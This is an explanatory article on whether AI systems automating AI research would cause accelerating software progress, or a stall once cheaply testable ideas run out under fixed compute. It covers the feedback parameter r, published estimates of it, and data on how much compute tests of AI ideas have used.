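# Depletion of Cheaply Testable AI Ideas and the Returns to Automated AI Research

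## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research behind the next generation of systems. If AI does all of that research, progress could speed up, since each improved system would be better at developing the next. The depletion of cheaply testable ideas is one proposed reason the speed-up might not last. Researchers can check some ideas in minutes on a single chip, while others can be tested only in training runs that use thousands of chips for weeks. If automated researchers work through the quick ideas first and the supply of chips stays the same, progress could be very fast for a time and then slow down.

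### Software progress

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and partly because researchers find better algorithms, data and training methods. Software progress is the second kind of improvement. Examples include the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and better filters for training text.

The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model needs 1,000 units of training compute to reach a certain test score, and a new training method gets a model to the same score with 500, the gain is 2. The developer can use less compute for the same performance, or use the full 1,000 units with the new method and get a model that would have taken 2,000 units with the old one. Researchers call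 those 2,000 units the "effective compute", which is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain. Gains multiply when the improvements do not interfere with each other, so a further gain of 1.5 would raise the total from 2 to 3, and three gains of 2 would make 8, or three doublings.

Nobody knows the pace of software progress well. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, guesses that the compute required for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.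 The two figures differ partly because Ho's also covers the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Using a single number also means assuming that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, but some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they grow with the size of the run.

### Three uses of computing power

An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research without human help. A laboratory that uses automated researchers has to divide its research chips among training the final model it plans to release, running experiments, and running the automated researchers themselves. An experiment usually involves training and testing smaller models to find out whether an idea works. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these experiments.

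Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for released models, so roughly 90% went to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that the rest paid for experiments at various sizes, basic research, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. They found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

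The OpenAI estimate is rough. It relies on documents that investors received in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over in its accounts, and assumed two. This guess matters little, since assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of the final runs to about 8%. It matters more that the figures measure dollars rather than computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

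Cunningham and colleagues cite the 90% as OpenAI's share of experiment compute. The figure matches that description only roughly, because it includes making synthetic data, which is hardly a test of an idea. They found no data on the compute that laboratories use to run automated researchers.

Even the generous reading leaves room for few large tests. If OpenAI had spent the remaining $4.5 billion on experiments as big as its final runs, it could have repeated that year's final runs nine times. Automation would make research labour far more plentiful, because a laboratory can use the chips that trained a model to run copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs about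 as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands, so on that estimate automation would multiply research labour about a thousandfold without increasing the number of chips.

### The feedback loop, with compute held fixed

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea that AI could speed up its own development to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan and colleagues describe the modern version as a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Software progress can also enlarge the workforce without making the systems cleverer. If it halves the compute that each automated researcher uses, the same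 chips can run twice as many.

Parts of the loop already operate. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human supervision; by August the figure was 26%. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

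Analysts of this loop usually assume fixed compute, meaning that total computing power does not grow during the period under study. One reason is speed. Chan and colleagues observe that a laboratory can use improved software in its research almost at once, whereas more and better chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Ord likewise treats compute as constant, on the assumption that it would grow much more slowly than self-reinforcing software. The other reason is that more capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, which yield more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues first hold compute fixed to separate the effect of software improving software from this economic loop.

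The assumption that compute stays fixed is plainly false as a forecast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adopt it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but also say there that hardware probably will not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Fixed compute is a fair approximation for a burst of progress lasting a few months. Over two years at that rate, however, the stock would grow about elevenfold, and an argument that depends on scarce chips would have to account for that growth.

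The feedback parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress in the loop accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. Even if r is below 1, a laboratory that goes from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones may see a one-time jump in its pace of progress before that pace starts to fall.

### The argument in four premises

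The depletion argument concerns how r would change after automation. It has four premises.

1. Ideas differ in test cost, the experiment compute and time it takes to learn whether an idea works at the scale where developers will use it. A cheap-to-test idea takes a small share of the available experiment compute, and an expensive-to-test idea takes a large share.
2. Automated researchers take the cheap-to-test ideas first.
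3. The stock of cheap-to-test ideas runs out faster than it refills. A stock of ideas here means the total improvement still available from ideas of one kind, counted in doublings of efficiency.
4. Cheap tests cannot replace costly ones. If an idea shows its value only in a large training run, no set of small runs or clever reasoning will settle the matter.

These premises imply that r is high early and low later. While there are still ideas that take little compute to test, adding automated researchers increases the number of ideas tested, because the tests barely draw on the fixed supply of chips. Once most of the remaining ideas take a lot of compute to test, additional researchers wait for the same chips, and doubling their number adds little. Progress therefore accelerates and then stalls. Here, a stall is a lasting fall in the pace of progress, though the pace may still be well above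 zero.

Two small cases show how widely ideas can differ in the time and computing needed to test them. A kernel is a short program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. An automated researcher that has rewritten a kernel can test it within minutes by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, checking that the outputs agree and comparing the times. The result largely carries over to the biggest training run, which repeats the same operation many times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, which made an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. The gain from any one such change is modest. If the operation takes up a tenth of training time, a 23% speed-up saves about 2% of the total.

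Some changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and the way information passes between them, can be tested only by training large models. A small model with the new design may do no better than one with the old design, or even slightly worse, yet the new design may do better in a large model. If the idea fails, most of the compute used to train the large models has produced only the knowledge that it failed.

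The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A kernel test that runs for six minutes on one chip uses 0.1 chip-hours, while an architecture test that runs for ten days on 5,000 chips uses 1.2 million. If a million automated researchers each ran one kernel test, they would use 100,000 chip-hours in total, a twelfth of what the single architecture test uses. A laboratory with fixed compute is therefore very unlikely to run short of chips for kernel tests but can easily run short of them for architecture tests.

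The argument needs all four premises. If every idea cost the same to test, there would be one stock of ideas and no reason for r to drop when a particular kind ran out. If automated researchers took cheap-to-test and expensive-to-test ideas in a random mixture, the gains from cheap-to-test ideas would be spread over the whole period, with no early rush. If the stock of cheap-to-test ideas refilled as fast as researchers drew on it, the acceleration would continue. If researchers could learn from small runs what they now need large runs to learn, many expensive-to-test ideas would become cheap to test, and the early phase could last much longer.

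Standard models of AI research use r to account for ideas getting harder to find as a field matures, and they often treat r as constant. The depletion argument adds a reason to expect r itself to fall, and to do so at a particular time, when the mix of remaining ideas shifts towards those that are costly to test. If that is right, a laboratory that measured r in the first months of automated research and projected it forward would overestimate the pace of later progress.

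### Proponents and critics

The premises come from different writers, who do not all draw the same conclusion. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, states the first premise most directly. Josephson separates "compute-independent" advances, which show benefits in small models, from "compute-dependent" advances, which show benefits only with a great deal of compute, and counts the transformer as compute-dependent. Josephson expects the pace of any self-improvement to depend on how easily AI systems can find compute-dependent advances.

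Cunningham and Shetty come close to the second premise with a model in which AI agents quickly pick the low-hanging fruit and then meet sharply diminishing returns. By low-hanging they mean easy for the agent rather than cheap to test, but they suggest that the two often go together because quick, inexpensive feedback helps make a problem easy for an agent. The overall pattern is what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", periods of accelerating progress that end when their source runs out or meets a bottleneck. Toner and colleagues report a related view among people who expect slow progress, which is that the tasks AI automates first are unusually easy to specify and assess, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

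The main critic, Tom Davidson, rejects something very like the fourth premise in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments and that some routes to better AI need no large experiments at all. The disagreement is one of degree. Davidson puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at only 10–40%. In an earlier Forethought report, he and Eth also grant a point close to the third premise, that past researchers may have found easy gains at each new scale of hardware, a source of gains that would run out if hardware stopped growing.

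Others leave the question open. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out to measure how well research labour can substitute for experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and ask the companies for more data.

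## The feedback parameter: what it measures and why it can change

According to the depletion argument, the feedback parameter, r, starts above 1 and later falls below it. Two opposing effects determine its value. Better software gives a laboratory more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find.

### Papers and doublings

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two effects with a toy model. All progress comes from papers, each automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of chips never changes. The only effect of better software is that the same chips can run more researchers. The laboratory begins with one researcher. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months it has two researchers.

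If the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle". If successive doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, starting with one researcher, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, each three-quarters as long as the one before. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. At the boundary between these two cases, the number of papers needed doubles each time (2, 4, 8) and every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

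The same numbers give r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research (all the research done so far). In the fizzle, the running total of papers goes 2, 8, 26, 80, and soon roughly triples with every doubling of software. A tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so r is about 1/1.58, or 0.63. In the accelerating case, the total eventually grows by only half with every doubling of software, so r is about 1.7.

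Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, because 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on add up to 8. Ord explains that no real process would do this, because it takes time to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Unless this time, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero, only a finite number of generations fit into eight months, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. An r above 1 means that progress is accelerating, but it does not imply a date at which progress becomes infinite.

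### The equation behind r

The toy model leaves out experiments, and it assumes that two researchers always achieve twice as much as one. Davidson and Thomas Houlden drop both simplifications in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Without the constants that only set the units, their version has three parts:

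- rate of improvement = R^λ × S^(1 − β)
- R = L^α × C^(1 − α)
- L = S

S is the level of software, and the rate of improvement is how much S rises each month. R is research input, which combines the automated researchers' labour, L, with a constant amount of experiment compute, C. The last line completes the feedback loop, since L rises in proportion to S when the number of chips is fixed.

Lambda (λ) accounts for researchers repeating some of each other's work when they work at the same time, and for tasks that have to wait for others. Davidson and Houlden's central value is 0.6, at which doubling research input raises the rate of improvement by only 52%.

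Beta (β) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If research input stays the same, each doubling of software takes 2^β times as long as the one before. At the central value of 0.25, that is 19% longer. In the toy example of a fizzle, where the work triples with each doubling, β is 1.58.

Alpha (α) is the weight of research labour (thinking) relative to experiment compute. At the central value of 0.5, doubling the automated researchers' labour while compute stays fixed raises research input by 41%. Research input would depend only on labour if α were 1, and only on experiment compute if α were 0.

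To find out whether the loop accelerates, divide the rate of improvement by S. This gives the proportional growth rate, R^λ × S^(−β). Because C is constant and L rises in step with S, R rises as S^α, and the growth rate therefore varies as S^(λ × α − β). Each time software doubles, the time it needs for the next doubling changes as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λ × α)

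Progress accelerates when r = λ × α / β is above 1, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

This ratio is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research labour, though the match is exact only under steady growth. If labour grows at a constant percentage rate, the equation implies that software's growth rate eventually settles at λ × α / β times that rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but they do not expect this shortcut to hold if self-improvement moves AI away from steady growth.

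At the central values, λ × α is 0.3, so r is 0.3 / 0.25, or 1.2. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.05) times as long as the last, or about 3% less time. If r stayed at 1.2, the pace of progress would double only after software had doubled 20 times, a millionfold improvement.

The parameter r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ × α. In Eth and Davidson's example, which ignores duplicated effort and experiments, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With the same r but λ × α at 0.3, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last.

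The formula also depends on how thinking and experiments combine. In the equation for R, a laboratory can always make up for scarce experiment compute with enough additional thinking, though the less compute it has, the more thinking it needs to replace each further unit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the conditions for accelerating progress in the two other cases. If thinking replaces experiments more easily than this, α drops out and progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If thinking replaces them less easily, research input has an upper limit however many researchers the laboratory adds. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that an explosion could then happen without automation, even with a constant number of human researchers.

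Some estimates of r leave out α. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines r as λ / β, as if thinking alone drove progress, and warns that this overstates the case for acceleration if experiments also matter. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, r is 2.4 when α is left out. Including α brings r below 1 if α is less than about 0.42, which could happen if the remaining ideas were mostly expensive to test.

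### The elasticity test

Cunningham and colleagues use a test that does not require a particular equation. Growth accelerates when a 1% rise in efficiency raises the absolute rate of improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs such as human labour and chips unchanged. The absolute rate is the amount of efficiency that researchers add each month, not the percentage. Suppose efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a month, which is 10% growth. If it rises by 20 a month once it reaches 200, growth is still 10%. If it instead rises by 25 a month, growth has accelerated to 12.5%.

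Economists call this kind of proportional response an elasticity. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the elasticity is 1 + λ × α − β. At the central values, it is 1.05 and r is 1.2. Both numbers cross 1 at the same point, so either works as a test. But Ord uses r for an elasticity, so comparing that figure directly with Davidson and Houlden's r would make a difference in definition look like a disagreement about AI.

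Cunningham and colleagues stress that a loop can pass the elasticity test today and fail it later, because the elasticity need not stay constant.

### The initial speed-up, r now and r later

Readers can easily confuse r with the initial speed-up, and its value at one moment with its values over the course of automated research.

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, since a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone else's work. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold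 jump in software progress when they were asked about the total, and a 28-fold jump when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose cautious figures partly because weaker AI systems may already have taken some of the easy gains before full automation.

Beta does not appear in this calculation, so a large jump does not show whether progress will then speed up or slow down. Suppose the jump is eightfold, r is 0.6 and λ × α is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of software at three months, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Progress slows from the start but stays above its old pace for almost 18 months. Software doubles 15 times in that period, which would have taken nearly four years at the old pace.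 An observer could easily mistake this for an accelerating feedback loop.

A forum post, *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, applies a similar distinction to the debate over compute bottlenecks. A formula for how labour and compute combine describes output within a single period, but whether software progress accelerates depends on how output changes over many periods, as the output of each becomes an input to the next.

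Even a reliable measurement of r would apply only to the time when it was made. Chan and colleagues say that an r above 1 accelerates progress "for as long as this condition holds". They calculate that an r between 1.2 and 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same caution in defining a software intelligence explosion. Growth accelerates locally if its rate is rising at the current level of technology, but an explosion requires the rate to keep rising at a sustained pace as technology improves without limit. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, and the long-run value of r is the smaller of two returns: the return on making automated work more efficient, which Tadepalli estimates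 at close to 1, and the return on widening the range of tasks that AI can do. If either return is too low, the whole loop eventually slows. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of large experiments would be an additional obstacle.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose r is 1.5 while software doubles ten times, then 0.5 while it doubles ten more times. A forecast based on the early value would predict continued acceleration and miss the later slowdown. Over the whole period, software doubles 20 times for about 27 doublings of cumulative research, so the average r is 0.75. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that progress had been slowing all along, even though it accelerated at first.

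### From 1.4 to 1.2

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so estimates of r come from data on human researchers. The conventional method, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Davidson and Houlden start from a result in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which relates the growing training efficiency of image-recognition systems to the growing number of researchers who published in the field. The central estimate of r is 1.4, which Davidson and Houlden adjust in five steps.

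| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable AI, not just more copies of it (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Allow for less growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Allow for a fixed scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that worsen by 2030 as software improves (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

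They then treat 1.2 as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. On a logarithmic scale, a little under 60% of that range lies above 1, so they estimate a chance of about 60% that progress will accelerate at first after the initial speed-up.

The steps nearly cancel out, and several are large enough to reverse the conclusion. The final estimate would be about 0.6 without the doubling for more capable AI, and about 0.8 without the step for improvements after the main training run. The evidence for the doubling comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

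The starting value of r is also open to dispute. Davidson and Houlden call the image-recognition data the best available. Epoch AI, which published both estimates, puts more weight on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep detailed records of their improvements and tests. For Stockfish, r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The image-recognition estimate comes from a single average growth rate, and its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. One reason to use it anyway is that training an image-recognition system is more like training a language model than tuning a chess program is. But if r started at 0.83, the same five steps would lower it to about 0.7, and progress would slow from the moment of full automation.

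Erdil and colleagues warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the returns in computer chess substantially. In a later article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say that empirical work on the question has so far used "flawed data and models". Economists have estimated r at about 0.3 for the whole US economy. Software research appears to have much better returns than research in general, but the data are insufficient to determine whether its r is above or below 1.

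### The cut for fixed hardware

The cut from 3 to 1.7 is the most important step for the depletion argument. It rests on the possibility, which Eth and Davidson raised earlier, that each new scale of hardware brought new easy gains. These gains would come from algorithms that work only at the new scale, which nobody had tried to develop before.

This differs from the previous step, from 4 to 3, which is about how many experiments researchers can run. More hardware lets them run more experiments the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. But Davidson and Houlden point out that it has not let them run more near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs have grown too. A halt in hardware growth would therefore reduce the number of near-frontier experiments less than it might seem.

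Davidson and Houlden base the size of the cut to 1.7 on two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. OpenAI's method leaves out most gains that depend on scale, since an improvement that works only in large training runs does not reduce the compute needed to reproduce an old and modest result. If research inputs grew equally fast in both cases, r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, so Davidson and Houlden multiply 3 by 9/16.

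That ratio is weak evidence. The two measurements use different methods and cover different years, so hardware scale may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's approach may also exclude too much. By 2019, reaching the fixed level of performance took 1/44 of the compute it had taken in 2012, so OpenAI was measuring progress on smaller and smaller training runs. A laboratory with fixed hardware would keep using its largest runs and could still benefit from ideas that help only at that size.

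Eth and Davidson made a similar but less precise correction in the earlier Forethought report. They lowered their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware stays constant. They expected the low end if progress requires large experiments, and the high end if developers can make a lot of progress with better prompts and scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Epoch AI sees further reason for caution because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which may mean that better hardware made some of the software gains possible.

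Davidson and Houlden's reason for cutting r does not quite match how they apply the cut. They describe each scale of hardware as bringing a stock of easy gains that then runs out, but they lower r by the same proportion from the first day of automation. If hardware stopped growing tomorrow, researchers would still have whatever easy gains remained at the current scale. In that case r could stay near 3 while automated researchers collected those gains, and fall only once they were gone. It is uncertain how fast they could collect them, since some would need near-frontier experiments. Still, a temporary period of high returns fits their reasoning at least as well as a permanently lower r.

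### A ceiling on software

If r stayed above 1 forever, software in Davidson and Houlden's equation would improve without limit. They prevent this by assuming a ceiling, the highest performance that any software could get from a given amount of compute. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above the software of the first fully automated laboratory. On rough estimates of the brain's lifetime computation, two to six of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The remaining four to ten come from ways AI might learn more efficiently than people do, such as better-organised teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. They admit that this involves a good deal of guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite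 is two orders of magnitude in three years, in the efficiency of training a model equivalent to GPT-2.

Under this assumption, progress accelerates until r falls to 1. Starting from 1.2, that happens after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration ends after a gain of a little under two orders of magnitude, or about 70-fold. Starting from 3.6, it lasts for almost three-quarters of the distance. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find a chance of about 60% that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. Adding a requirement that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up hardly changes these figures.

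The smooth decline in r is a simplifying assumption, and the paper says it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is close to the ceiling, or they might worsen much sooner, "perhaps because many OOMs of improvement require massive computational experiments that are not available" (OOMs are orders of magnitude). The second possibility is the depletion argument in brief, and the model does not represent it.

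In the model, r depends only on how far software as a whole is from its limit, but one class of ideas can run out while that limit is still very far away. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels. If today's kernels reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, all future work on them can at most double their efficiency, however much remains to be discovered elsewhere. Progress stops at Davidson and Houlden's ceiling, and more chips would not raise that ceiling, because it limits what software can do with each unit of compute. By contrast, when the ideas that take little compute to test run out, progress continues more slowly on those that take more, and more chips would speed it up again.

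The two patterns could be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose r starts at 1.7 and software can improve by 11 orders of magnitude before it reaches the ceiling. If r declines smoothly, it is still about 1.5 after a tenfold improvement and reaches 1 only after about four and a half orders of magnitude. Suppose instead that r stays at 1.7 until the cheaply testable ideas run out, and that those ideas can improve software by two orders of magnitude in total. After the same tenfold improvement, r would still be 1.7, higher than in the smooth case, even though half the stock of those ideas would be gone.

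## What makes an idea cheap or expensive to test

To predict when cheaply testable ideas will run out, a forecaster needs to know which ideas are cheap to test. Kernels and some architectural changes are easy to classify, but many of the ideas behind today's language models are not, including the transformer, which brought the largest gain.

### Size, number and waiting time

The cost of testing an idea depends on how large the smallest reliable run must be, how many runs are needed, and how long the result takes.

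A run is reliable if it shows what would happen at the scale where developers will use the idea. Researchers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and some ideas give misleading results in small runs. Ho suggests that two important methods, training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to reason, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A quick test on GPT-2 would probably have led a laboratory to the wrong conclusion about them.

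The number of runs a test needs depends partly on noise. Two runs of the same design end with slightly different scores because they start from different random values, so researchers often repeat a test several times. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Finding good settings for a new design also takes runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran 88 short trials per architecture before comparing architectures, trying eight learning rates (which control how much a model changes at each training step) at each of 11 model sizes.

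Waiting time matters separately from compute because some runs depend on the results of earlier ones. Ten one-hour runs take an hour side by side on separate chips, but ten hours if the design of each depends on the result of the one before, even though the compute is the same. An automated researcher that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would still have to wait the ten hours.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has the best data on how much compute tests of AI ideas have used. Barnett listed 36 ideas used to train two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each idea, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives seven examples, with hardware converted into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

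| Idea | What it changes | Operations | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| Rotary position embedding | How a model represents word order | 1 × 10^20 | 1 |
| FlashAttention | How a chip carries out part of the transformer's work | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | How chips share the memory that training needs | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P | How thousands of chips divide up a training run | Negligible | 480 |
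| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance between model size and amount of data | 1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction | Number of words a model predicts at once | 4 × 10^23 | Not known |

Testing a quarter of the 36 ideas took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are better ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some still need hundreds of chips at once, but only briefly. About half of the 36 ideas could have been tested with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

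Whether a test takes a lot of compute also depends on how much the laboratory has. Barnett puts the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so even multi-token prediction, which used the most compute of any idea on the list, needed only 0.4% to 4% as much as one such run. Among ideas that used a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Tests therefore seem to have become smaller relative to the runs they were meant to improve.

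These figures understate the compute used to develop the ideas because they leave out failed experiments, early exploration, later checks at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. But the researchers may also have used more compute than they needed. Barnett found that those with more hardware ran larger experiments, so some of the growth in test size may only reflect the hardware available.

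### Difficulty, value and cost

An idea can be hard to think of but cheap to test. Nobody published the transformer until 2017, yet a single H100 could repeat all the training in the original paper in about a day. The Chinchilla scaling laws answer an obvious question, how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, but finding the answer took about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer experiments.

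The size of an idea's gain is also a poor predictor of how much compute it takes to test. The transformer used the fourth-least compute of the 27 ideas whose compute use could be measured. A large gain can even reduce the compute a test needs, because a few runs are enough to distinguish it from noise.

An idea may be worth far more in a large run and still show clear promise in a small one. The resources needed to test an idea are therefore easy to confuse with how much its value depends on scale. Josephson, for example, concludes that the largest advances, which were compute-dependent, "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate".

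### A gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues describe scale-dependence by writing the compute-efficiency gain as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^20 operations to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10^19, then f(10^20) is 10. The gain is scale-independent if f has the same value at every C.

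Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, points out that a single test would be enough to measure a gain known to be scale-independent, but a scale-dependent gain needs tests at many sizes. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind they have, so they need to test at two or more sizes to find out.

For language models, f often has a simple form. Researchers usually judge these models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Loss tends to fall with compute along a power law:

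loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the method, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the losses of an old and a new method equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

As compute increases, the gain stays constant if the two exponents are equal and grows if the new method has the larger exponent.

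The gain from an idea can also shrink in larger training runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Muon, a popular recent optimizer, beat the standard AdamW, but its advantage shrank in larger runs. The advantage of a new optimizer, ADANA, also shrank at one setting, but at another it grew with scale and reached savings of about 40%. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

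Ideas whose f starts below 1 are the most troublesome for a laboratory with fixed compute. For example, a hypothetical idea might have an f of 0.5 at 10^19 operations that grows by 50% with each tenfold increase in compute. It does harm at 10^19 and 10^20, begins to help a little before 10^21, and gives a gain of 5.7 at 10^25. A researcher who tried it only once, at 10^19, would drop it. If the researcher also tried it at 10^17 and 10^18, the values would be 0.22, 0.33 and 0.5, and the trend might suggest that the idea was worth a larger run. The section "Whether small experiments can replace large ones" covers how far to trust such trends.

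### Where past gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and others that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to measure how much it contributes. They ran these on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), whereas today's leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

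Most components contributed little. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.17. Rotary position embedding improved it by 1.44, and replacing an older optimizer with AdamW improved it by 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

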